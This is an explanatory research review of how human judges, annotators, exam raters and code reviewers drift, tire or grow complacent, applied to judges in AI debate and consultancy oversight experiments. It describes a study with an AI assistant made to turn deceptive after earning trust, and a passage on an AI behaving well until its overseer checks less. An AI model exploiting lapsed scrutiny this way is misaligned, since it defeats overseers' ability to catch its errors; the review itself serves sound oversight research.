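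Most of this research compares earlier decisions with later ones, without random assignment or a prediction fixed in advance. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined two million visits to Israeli military clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m. Emergency referrals rose during the morning, dipped after lunch and rose again.

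Gutman and colleagues attribute both the fall in sick notes and the rise in referrals to fatigue, but soldiers who come to a clinic at eight may be more ill than those who come at four. The researchers also measured antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections, and X-rays for back pain, because earlier work suggested that both were sensitive to fatigue. Neither showed a consistent trend. Without a prediction about direction, any change in sick notes or referrals could be read as a sign of fatigue.

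The strongest evidence from finance is a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts. As analysts issued more forecasts in a day, they became less accurate and relied more on shortcuts. Forecasts can be checked against actual earnings, unlike urgency ratings, so this is evidence that judgement got worse rather than just changed. But analysts choose their own order and tend to deal with important companies first, so later forecasts may be worse partly because analysts care less about the companies they leave until later.

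A study can show that a run of decisions changes judgement only if it compares tired and fresh people on similar cases at the same time of day, and if the researchers predict the change beforehand. The comparison of overlapping shifts in Sweden comes closest. The comparison around breaks is weaker because the researchers inferred breaks from gaps between calls, and some nurses may have spent those gaps on paperwork. Randomly assigned breaks would be better than either. The cases in the parole studies are arguably comparable, but the cause remains unclear. A pattern by time of day, even across two million visits, establishes very little about fatigue.

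### From nurses to judges of AI arguments

The Swedish result makes it harder to assume that Joan's verdicts will get worse just because she has made many of them. The morning nurses had worked almost twice as long as her whole afternoon and made about twice as many decisions, but their ratings barely differed from those of colleagues who had just arrived.

However, the researchers had no correct answers to compare with the ratings. If tired nurses had overrated some calls and underrated others, the errors could have cancelled out in the average. The same could happen in debate, where each side is equally likely to be right. In the rational inattention model, a judge with no reason to favour either side has no default verdict. With the same two information costs as before, her accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%, but she would still choose each side half the time, so a researcher who looked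 only for a shift in her verdicts would miss the decline.

The nurses also had strong reasons to keep trying. They were trained specialists speaking to a patient, and software prompted them about symptoms. Judges of AI arguments are often temporary workers whose mistakes hurt nobody. In the consultancy example, halving the value of a correct verdict raises the share of flawed answers that Joan accepts from 25% to 75% before she is tired. The extra effort of checking when tired then raises it to 100%. Low stakes therefore raise the share more than tiredness does in this example, and the Swedish study cannot show how people behave when little depends on the answer.

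Joan also has more control over her effort than a nurse, who has to keep listening and asking questions until she can advise the caller. Joan can skim a transcript or decline another round. Some psychologists think people with such control are less likely to become fatigued, because they can ease off before they tire. If so, Joan might feel fine at four o'clock but be reading less than she did at one.

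When a judge puts in less effort, her verdict will depend on which one is easiest to give. For the parole judges, that was refusal, which took less time and fewer words. In a consultancy, it is probably acceptance, especially if she has to explain any flaw she reports. In a debate, it is the verdict that matches her first impression.

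## What happens to people who label or score for weeks?

The Swedish nurses worked shifts of six to eight hours, but many people who judge AI output return to the same task for weeks. Annotators and exam raters do too. Annotators label text or images used to train AI models, and exam raters score students' answers. Both groups make long runs of similar judgements, usually without learning whether they were right. Exam raters also spend their days reading arguments, much as Joan does.

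### Three students and 3,500 tweets

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded the time of every label in a project that ran from mid-March to late May. Three students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, labelled tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then labelled seven batches of 500. The software did not show them one another's labels.

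Nobody had an answer key for the tweets, so the researchers measured how often the students agreed. They used a version of kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where P is the share of paired labels that match and k is the number of labels available. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is what people would get by picking labels at random. In the first batch kappa was 0.92. With five labels, that means two students gave the same label about 94% of the time. By the seventh batch kappa was 0.60, or about 68%. The steepest fall, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on a common scale and gives no hint of the decline.

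The students' labels also became more repetitive. In the practice round, each student gave the same label to an average of 1.4 to 1.5 tweets in a row, and by the last two batches the average was 1.7 to 1.9. The trend was clearest in two of the three students, who also produced more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch onwards. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in practice to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch.

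Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that the students had become less engaged and were labelling partly on autopilot. That would explain all three changes, but each also has other plausible causes.

### Was it fatigue?

Rushing does not seem to explain the drop in agreement, because agreement did not fall as the students sped up. Their speed increased most between the first and second batches, when agreement was steady, and agreement fell most after their speed had levelled off. Students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they all labelled the same way.

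The total work was also small. At ten seconds each, 3,500 tweets take less than ten hours, and the students had ten weeks. Labelling might have tired them within a sitting, and they may well have grown bored with it, but so little work seems unlikely to have caused mental fatigue that built up from March to May.

The students may have been tired for other reasons. The fifth batch coincided with the end of a university quarter, when they had many deadlines and tests, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that this pressure led the students to spread their labelling over more days.

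The time between the students' labels mattered more than anything else the researchers measured. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets all three labelled within a minute of one another. It was 0.80 when the first and last labels were between a minute and a day apart, and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh.

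This change in timing could account for most of the decline. In a batch where the students labelled two thirds of the tweets within a minute of one another and the rest within a day, these figures would give a kappa of 0.92, the same as in the first batch. If they labelled every tweet more than a day apart, kappa would be 0.65, not far above the seventh batch's. But the widely spaced labels mostly come from the later batches, when the students may have been less careful. Comparing close and distant labels within the same batch would help separate the effect of timing from that of carelessness.

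The researchers suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. If this were the whole explanation, agreement should fall gradually as the time between their labels increases.

It drops sharply after the first minute, then stays at 0.80 for gaps of up to a day, although only 120 tweets had gaps of a minute to an hour.

The labels given within a minute of one another may not have been fully independent. If one student takes ten seconds per tweet and another takes eleven, they will be a minute apart after 60 tweets. To stay together over 901 tweets, the three students probably had to start together and wait for one another, perhaps in the same room. They could then have talked about difficult cases, even though the software hid their labels. Agreement of about 98% is also surprisingly high, given that the researchers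 say the line between negative and neutral is often ambiguous.

If the students did confer, this inflated their early agreement, and part of the fall to 0.60 came from their beginning to work alone. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators label the same tweets together in real time. This would probably raise kappa, but it might do so by spreading one person's mistakes to the others.

The longer runs are ambiguous too. Even a careful annotator produces runs by chance, and more of them when one label is common. If tweets arrive in random order, the average run is about

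1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²),

where pᵢ is the share of tweets that receive label i. In the final dataset, 43% of tweets were neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.6. A student who came to label 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85 while reading every one of them closely. The runs could therefore reflect drift towards one label, or a different mix of tweets, as easily as inattention.

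Harder tweets are a less likely cause of the disagreement. Kappa was almost the same for long and short tweets, and almost the same whether or not a language-identification program ranked Setswana as a tweet's most probable language. But these are crude measures of difficulty, and neither would detect an increase in irony.

### The first 25 tweets

Annotators also speed up at the start of a task, and this early change looks much more like learning. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018) studied labels from 44 students in Germany and Turkey who had read tweets about a 2016 US presidential debate. Time per tweet fell over roughly the first 25 tweets, then levelled off.

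The faster labels could still have been worse. To check, Räbiger (2018), in *Analyzing Crowd Workers’ Learning Behavior to Obtain More Reliable Labels*, trained simple programs to predict each student's labels from examples of that student's own work. Programs trained on later labels predicted better than those trained on labels from the start of the session. The students had apparently become more consistent as well as quicker, as expected if they were learning, though consistent labels can still be wrong.

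The speed-up lasted for about 20 tweets among students asked to label 50, and about 40 among those asked to label 150. Räbiger suspects that a progress bar encouraged the first group, because each tweet moved it further than it did for the second group. A fixed number of practice items may therefore not get everyone past the learning stage.

Räbiger found only weak signs of fatigue in the students at the Turkish university who labelled 150 tweets. Their labelling times became slightly more varied after the eightieth tweet. A few said they had felt tired and had started to worry when classmates with shorter tasks began leaving. The later analysis by Räbiger and colleagues used only each student's first 50 labels, partly to avoid fatigue, so it can't show whether the gains lasted.

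The Setswana students' early speed-up probably also came from learning, since they worked faster in the second batch and their agreement did not fall. The later fall in agreement needs a separate explanation.

### Sudden lapses and changes between days

An average over many annotators can hide a few who change abruptly. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individuals who each sorted 200 small images into categories, with ten attention checks. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, passing only six of the checks. Another, who passed eight, improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

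The researchers chose these people because their accuracy changed, so the cases don't show how common such changes are. But they show that a decline can be sudden and that an annotator who passes most attention checks can still get worse. If Joan disengaged like the first annotator, her average for the afternoon might look acceptable even though her last few verdicts were close to guesses.

Standards can also shift between sessions while staying steady within them. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. One of them judged 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, a pattern that tiredness building up during a session would not produce. The second batch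 came after the researchers had analysed the first, so knowledge of the early results may have contributed.

The researchers had also hidden repeated examples in the list, and this annotator labeled 67 of the 80 the same way both times. But a rise from 5.6% to 10.0% would change only three or four labels in 80, so it could easily go undetected in a set of repeats that size.

With so few measurements, people who model annotator fatigue have had to guess at its effect. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) simulated a system that assigns items to annotators according to their past accuracy, mood and tiredness. Mortágua found no measured values for the effect of fatigue on such tasks, so the simulation assumed that annotators lose either 2% or 4% of their performance after 50 labels and the same again after every 20 more.

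Those rates become implausible over a long session. Someone who labelled 500 tweets in one sitting would lose 46% at the lower rate and 92% at the higher one. The simulated system made fewer errors when it took fatigue into account, but this was almost inevitable because the simulation was built so that fatigue caused errors.

### Exam raters who become harsher or kinder

Exam boards have reason to study drift, since a student's mark should not depend on the day someone read the essay. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT*, looked at whether people who scored an American exam in English literature became harsher or more lenient, became less accurate, or began to use parts of the scale differently, for example by giving more middling scores. In signal detection terms, a change in harshness resembles a shift in the criterion, c, and a loss of accuracy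 resembles a fall in sensitivity, d′.

A rater whose average score drops may have become harsher, or may have received weaker essays. Researchers often separate these with a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the student's ability, the difficulty of the question and the severity of the rater together. In one version, the odds of receiving score m instead of the score just below it are

ln[P(m) / P(m−1)] = θ − δ − βₜ − τₘ,

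where θ is the student's ability, δ is the difficulty of the question, βₜ is the rater's severity in period t and τₘ is how hard it is to move up to score m. If a rater is equally likely to give a borderline essay either of two neighbouring scores, and βₜ then rises by 0.5, the chance of the higher score falls from 50% to about 38%.

The model can only do this if something connects the raters and periods. Wolfe and colleagues used benchmark essays scored by many raters. Raters can also rescore a set of old answers later, which Donoghue and Sgammato call trend scoring in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Because the answers have not changed, a consistent rise or fall in their scores must come from a change in how they were scored.

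The direction of drift varies. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and found that both harsh and lenient raters moved towards the mean. This would make raters agree more over time, the opposite of what happened in the Setswana project. But the raters' supervisors were receiving feedback on drift and passing it on, which may have caused the convergence. Some of it may also be statistical, because raters who look extreme in one period partly by chance tend to look less extreme in the next.

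The clearest effect size comes from a study of school tests in several US states between 2016 and 2018. Researchers at the testing company Measurement Incorporated conducted the study, and the company describes the results in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019). The researchers compared raters' scores with experts' scores for the same answers. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable over the three years, while raters became slightly harsher on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly harsher on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others.

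The combined effect on students' scores was less than one point, on scales that spanned between 432 and 582 points. This is weaker evidence about individual raters, because a final score combines many answers, and harsh marking in one place can offset lenient marking in another. In an oversight experiment, one judge's verdict often decides the whole case, so there is no other verdict to offset an error.

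Experience does not seem to prevent these changes. In *Rater effects on essay scoring*, Leckie and Baird (2011) found that novices, experienced raters and team leaders were about equally accurate on an English essay, and that their accuracy changed in similar ways. Individual raters, however, varied considerably over time.

Exam raters also get more help keeping their standards consistent than most judges of AI arguments do. They train on a scoring guide, and supervisors often check their work against known answers. Joan has only a transcript and her own sense of what counts as a serious flaw, so her standard might drift further.

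She could also drift towards 50%, because she states a probability as well as choosing a side. If she used to give the correct answer 80% and now gives it 60%, she still picks the right side, but her score for that debate falls by about 0.42. A researcher who counted only correct verdicts would miss this drift.

### People who compare chatbot answers

Among annotators, those who choose between chatbot answers affect AI training most directly. Published measurements of how their choices change over a shift are hard to find. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit for such changes. Earlier research on annotator bias mostly concerned lasting differences between people, such as background or opinions, whereas this framework concerns changes within one person as working conditions change. The paper treats distortion of AI training from these changes as a possibility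 to investigate.

The school-test results suggest that this distortion would matter most when raters drift in the same direction. A reward model learns from many raters, so much of the drift may cancel out if some become harsher while others become more lenient. But if tired raters all begin to favour the longer or more confident answer, the model will learn that preference no matter how many raters are added.

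*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes how a shared preference of this kind could arise. Raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, they may judge it by whichever stands out. The paper recommends realistic deadlines, pay that does not penalise careful work, and a review of unusually fast ratings. The first two seem sensible whether or not raters tire. The review might catch people who are not reading at all, but it would have found little in the Setswana data, because the students spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the ones they agreed on.

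## Do people check an AI less as they gain experience with it?

A judge of AI output often sees the same system's work repeatedly, so she can learn how often it is right and decide how closely to check the next piece. An exam rater has less to go on, because she marks essays by many students and one good essay tells her little about the next. Long before chatbots existed, aviation psychologists were asking whether people who monitor a familiar system cut back their checking too far.

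### Automation complacency

NASA's manual for classifying aircraft incidents defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may make people less vigilant because they assume, without justification, that all is well. Complacency is hard to measure because the assumption has to be unjustified, so a researcher must know how much checking would have been reasonable as well as how much people did.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three jobs on one screen, as in a simplified cockpit. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel tanks and watched four gauges for faults. A computer program corrected most of the gauge faults, and the participants had to catch the rest. The researchers told them to concentrate on the target and the fuel tanks, but warned them that the program was not completely reliable.

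Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. In one group, the program caught the same number in each ten-minute period, 14 for some people and 9 for others. In the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one period to the next.

The groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. After about 40 minutes, people with the changeable program were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant program caught far fewer. Both groups had done well when they watched the gauges without any help. Uncaught faults corrected themselves after ten seconds, so someone looking elsewhere might never learn that she had missed one.

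People using the less reliable constant program were no better at catching its failures than people using the more reliable one. If they had matched their checking to the program's reliability, they would have watched it more closely. The researchers suggest that people form a fixed view of a device early on and have no reason to revise it if the device always behaves the same way.

The decline also depended on people having other work to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When watching the gauges was their only job, people caught the program's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

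Other researchers doubt that complacency is the right explanation. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes how to calculate the most efficient way to divide attention between the jobs. When applied to earlier data, the method showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

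Joan's position resembles the one with three jobs, because checking the summaries competes with the rest of judging a debate.

### An assistant that turned deceptive

Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, followed 917 people as they got used to a modern AI assistant. Participants answered three rounds of three questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each answer was in a set of short or longer videos.

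Some people had only the videos, while others could also question an AI with access to them. For part of this second group, the AI was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, began to give plausible but false answers in the third.

Among people with an AI, the share who asked it about the video without watching the relevant passage rose between the first and third rounds, by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. The share who watched the passage without asking the AI fell by 10 points for short videos and 6 for long ones. The researchers designed the whole study to take about 20 minutes, so these habits changed quickly.

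In the third round, the deceptive AI gave wrong answers more than 90% of the time. People answered without having watched the relevant passage 45% of the time for short videos and 60% of the time for long ones, and they got only about 20% of those answers right. Without AI, people who skipped the relevant passage in a long video got about half their answers right, so the deceptive AI was worse than no help.

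Watching the passage protected people a good deal. Their accuracy was only 5 to 9 points lower than that of people who watched without an AI. But average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 whether or not the AI was deceptive, so most people who were wrong did not seem to suspect it.

A minority did become more careful. With short videos, 7.9% of people asked the AI and then checked its answer against the video when the AI was helpful, compared with 15.7% when it was deceptive. With long videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%.

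People chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways, so watching may explain only part of the difference. The study also had no group that encountered the deceptive AI in the first round. Some people would presumably have believed it immediately, so without such a group we can't tell how many of the errors came from trust built up over the first two rounds. Møller and colleagues are careful to describe their result as a combination of earlier trust and later unreliability.

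Relying on the AI also made sense at first, because in the first two rounds it gave good answers and saved time, especially with long videos. This approach hurt people in the third round because it stopped working and they had no sign that it had.

### Seven months of code review

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar change in ordinary work. AI coding agents submit proposed software changes, called pull requests, and a human reviewer can approve them, comment on them or ask for revisions. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents.

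They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last, while requests for revisions halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest stayed the same.

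The researchers checked several other explanations. Pull requests did not get shorter over the period, which counts against the idea that the later ones were simpler. When they modelled each person's approvals using both the date and the number of reviews that person had done so far, the number of reviews mattered and the date hardly did. However, each person's review count rises with the date, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so this method can only roughly separate the two.

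Between January and June, approval of pull requests written by people in the same software projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, while approval of the agents' work rose. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient towards everything. But developers may have started giving the simpler jobs to agents and keeping the harder ones for themselves, which would raise approval of the agents' work and lower approval of people's work even if reviewers were as careful as ever.

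The study's main gap is that it has no measure of code quality. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, so the later code may have deserved approval more often. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent. The code would then improve as each reviewer gained experience, and the comparison with the date would not reveal it.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect as deeply as before. This argument is not convincing, because the number of comments depends on how many faults a reviewer finds as well as how hard she looks. If the code improved, a reviewer who read every line would also approve more and comment less.

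The timing data don't settle whether reviewers checked less, either. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which may reflect a growing backlog. Because the wait includes time the reviewer spent doing other things, it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

### Habituation or justified trust?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They also draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point, which she called an irony of automation, that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

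*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

Checking takes effort, though, and it would be wasteful to check a reliable AI as closely after a hundred good answers as after one. Someone whose trust is justified and someone who is merely habituated will both approve more and check less. They should differ when an answer is likely to be wrong or an error would have serious consequences, because a person with justified trust still checks those answers. Telling them apart requires separate acceptance rates for right and wrong AI answers, which the code review study could not provide.

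In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave doctors a series of 30 cases to diagnose, all with known correct answers, and advice from a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. For each case, the doctors made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's and could then change their minds. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI.

When the AI contradicted a doctor's first diagnosis with a wrong one, the doctor switched to it 26% of the time if trust in the AI was high and 8% if trust was lower. But doctors also rejected correct advice that contradicted them more often when trust was low, 68% of the time compared with 40% otherwise.

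The simulation drew each piece of advice independently, so a run of good advice did not make the next piece any better. Doctors who became more trusting after such a run were responding partly to luck. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so some of the difference may have come from other traits of the doctors who trusted the AI. Trust in this experiment could fall as well as rise because the doctors learned of every error, whereas in the cockpit experiment a person who had stopped looking could miss the evidence that should have made her look again.

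### When checking stops paying

Suppose Joan is reviewing an AI's answers to questions about stories. She starts out expecting 25% of the answers to be wrong, and after each one researchers tell her whether it was right. How long should she keep checking?

One way to represent her starting belief is a Beta(1,3) distribution. This treats her as if she had already seen one wrong answer and three right ones. After n more answers, of which w were wrong, the error rate she should expect is

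(1 + w) / (4 + n).

Before she has seen any answers, this is 1/4, or 25%. After 30 right answers and no wrong ones, it is 1/34, or about 3%.

Now suppose that a check always finds an error if there is one, and that missing an error is ten times as bad as having to do a check. Checking is then worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 10%. She should therefore check at the start, when the chance is 25%, but not after 30 right answers, when it is about 3%.

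Joan reaches the break-even point after six right answers, and from the seventh onwards checking is no longer worthwhile. If she checks seven answers and then stops, she is acting sensibly on what she knows, though a researcher watching her might think she had become careless.

The result depends heavily on how bad a missed error is. If missing one error is as bad as doing 100 checks, Joan should keep checking until she has seen 96 right answers in a row.

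It also depends on feedback. If nobody told Joan which answers were right, she could find out only by checking. Because she stopped checking after seven answers, she would never see the other 23 results that were supposed to bring her estimate down to 3%, and her trust would be based on those seven however long she had worked with the AI.

### Errors that cluster and systems that change

The formula assumes that every answer is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose 95% of questions are routine, with an error rate of 1%, and 5% are hard, with an error rate of 40%. The overall error rate is still about 3%, so Joan's estimate is accurate on average. But when she skips a check on a hard question, the expected loss from errors is four times the effort she saves.

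| What Joan checks, per 100 answers | Checks | Errors missed | Total cost, in checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Nothing | 0 | 2.95 | 29.5 |
| Only the hard questions | 5 | 0.95 | 14.5 |

If a user can recognise the hard questions, her best policy is to check only those. A large drop in checking can therefore be consistent with good judgement, as long as she still checks the hard questions. Thirty right answers to routine questions should not make her any more confident in the answer to a hard one.

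The formula also assumes that the AI's accuracy stays the same. Suppose the AI has given 30 right answers and then, like the assistant in the video study, starts to get nearly everything wrong. Joan's estimate rises only to 5.7% after one wrong answer and 8.3% after two. She starts checking again only after the third, and by then the errors she has missed are as bad for her as the work of 30 checks. The longer the AI's good record, the more errors it takes before she starts checking again.

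This applies when the judge gets feedback. Without it, a judge who has stopped checking has no new evidence and may never notice the change. Occasional random checks reduce this danger with little effort. If Joan checks one answer in ten and the AI suddenly becomes wrong 90% of the time, she will miss an average of about nine errors before a check catches one. Over 100 answers, she loses as much by making those checks as by missing one error.

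The calculation is least useful when the AI's behaviour depends on how closely people are watching. An AI that behaved well until its judge began checking less would have a good record up to that point, which would make checking less seem reasonable. Oversight protocols are partly meant to catch dishonest systems, so their designers cannot rely on a good record to predict the next answer.

In a consultancy where the adviser is wrong half the time, a judge's estimate of the adviser's error rate should never fall as low as 3%. She could still come to trust part of the adviser's output, such as its summaries, if that part had been accurate so far.

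### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Some experienced users seem to change how they check, as well as how much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks permission before each action, but users can let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750.

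Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the figures only partly support it. Someone who has turned off permission requests can no longer refuse a bad action and has to interrupt the agent to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if people caught fewer errors overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In a sample that Anthropic classified, 32% were to give the agent missing technical context or correct it, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who dislike the product may also give up long before their 750th session, leaving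 the more trusting users in the experienced group.

The evidence for justified trust is stronger among Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Other evidence from the same product is less reassuring. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. A high rate is expected, since most requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they haven't simply stopped exercising judgement. They may check a plan more carefully because it affects everything that follows, or they may just have stronger preferences about it.

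Anthropic tested whether people read the requests by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command was a planted item, a case with a known answer that researchers mix in to test the judge. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

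The company was arguing for an automatic alternative to human approval. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who had approved 50 requests before the dangerous one may also have clicked fastest from the start. Still, the command was dangerous regardless of the agent's earlier record, so approving it is more direct evidence of failing scrutiny than a rising approval rate is.

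The earlier calculation wouldn't justify the testers' behaviour if they were approving the same commands in real work. Reading a short command takes seconds, while approving a destructive one could lose days of work. If the loss equals the time needed for a thousand checks, reading each command is worthwhile unless the risk is below one in a thousand. Seeing 50 harmless requests isn't enough to show that the risk is that low.

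### Experience and tiredness

The testers' refusal rate fell as they gained experience with the agent, but they were also getting more tired, or at least more bored. We cannot tell from the study how much of the fall came from experience and how much from fatigue or boredom. The video study has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because attention can flag within twenty minutes and people who wanted to finish could save effort by asking the AI.

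Tiredness within a single session probably didn't cause the trend in the code review study, because the trend built up over months. But waits had grown longer by the end, so reviewers may have been busier, and a busy reviewer might skim even if she trusted the agent no more than before.

The cockpit experiment comes closest to isolating experience, because both groups did the same work for the same length of time. Tiredness alone therefore cannot explain why people with the constant program missed so many more of its failures. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched the program off without telling anyone. The group that had missed more failures then improved, though it did not catch up with the other group. If its members had only been tired, they should not have improved at the end.

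In a long session, experience and tiredness can also reinforce each other, so that a tired judge needs much less evidence before she stops checking the AI. In the worked example, Joan stops checking after seven right answers. If tiredness makes each check feel like twice the effort while a missed error matters as much as before, the break-even point rises from 10% to 20%, and she stops after two right answers.

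Joan's twenty-minute break should relieve her tiredness but not change her habit of trusting the debaters' summaries. She might start checking them again if the researchers gave her debaters she had never worked with.

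## What do AI oversight experiments show about judges' effort?

Studies of code reviewers, nurses and exam raters offer only indirect evidence of how people judging AI arguments might change over a long stretch of work. Several research teams have had people judge AI arguments, in some cases for weeks. The teams were comparing oversight protocols rather than studying fatigue, but they recorded how much work each judge did, and some examined how mistakes came about.

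*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of science-fiction questions as Michael and colleagues, but only with AI models as debaters and consultants. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues asked freelancers to check an AI's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Carro and colleagues had people judge debates about little-known developments in science and technology.

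| Experiment | Judges | Cases per judge | A typical case | Spread over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | about 22 on average | three or four rounds | February to August 2023 |
| Khan and colleagues, main test | 21 | 47 | three rounds, up to 900 words | four weeks |
| *Confirmation bias*, main study | 106 | 48 | about 20 minutes of online research | several weeks |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 | 1 | up to 600 words | a single sitting |

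Joan's afternoon is heavy by these standards. Her twelve debates are about what a judge in the second experiment averaged in a week.

### When another round is worth the effort

Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to stop, so their experiment provides the most direct record of how much work judges were willing to do. As in Joan's case, each judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, which rewards confidence in the right answer and deducts 0.05 for each extra round. Without the penalty, a judge could keep asking questions until the debaters had quoted most of the story, and the experiment would no longer test how well she can judge with limited time and attention.

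The researchers kept the penalty for each round small so that judges would have good reason to continue. A well-calibrated judge can expect a score of about −0.47 at 90% confidence and about −0.40 at 92%. A round that raises her confidence from 90% to 92% therefore adds about 0.07 to her expected score, which is more than the 0.05 penalty.

A judge whose stated probabilities are accurate should continue if she expects the next round to give her more than 0.05 bits of information, where one bit takes her from 50% to certainty. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round in debates between people, but 0.01 or less in consultancy and in debates between AI models. By this measure, the average extra round was worth having only in debates between people.

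Judges ended debates between people after 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies with a human consultant after 4.0. Their average score in those consultancies was −1.24, lower than the −1 they would have scored by answering 50% and stopping immediately. They could not know beforehand which rounds would be useless, and some of those rounds misled them. Still, judges who mainly wanted to finish would not have continued longest in the human consultancies, where they learned the least.

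Judges ended some debates too early, and Michael and colleagues suggest that this was because another round took time and effort that the scoring did not count. Even a slight reluctance would be enough, since the benefit of an average round of debate was only 0.04 points. Judges were paid by the hour and had no financial reason to hurry, so the reluctance would have to come from boredom, dislike of the task or having something better to do.

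A judge can feel all of those in her first debate of the day. Stopping early shows that she doesn't think another round is worth the trouble. Mental fatigue would make her stop after fewer rounds in later debates, and the average number of rounds can't show whether she did.

### Inattention among the mistakes

Michael and colleagues also read the transcripts of cases that judges got wrong and labelled the causes, often more than one per case. In 38% of the mistaken verdicts on debates between people, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after one round.

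These percentages come from few cases. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, so they made about 24 mistakes, and the two percentages represent about nine and six verdicts.

They also lack a comparison with correct verdicts. If judges ended a quarter of all their debates after one round, a quarter of their mistakes would come in one-round debates even if stopping early did no harm. The researchers knew the right answer when they assigned the labels, and an overlooked argument seems clearer to someone who knows it was correct.

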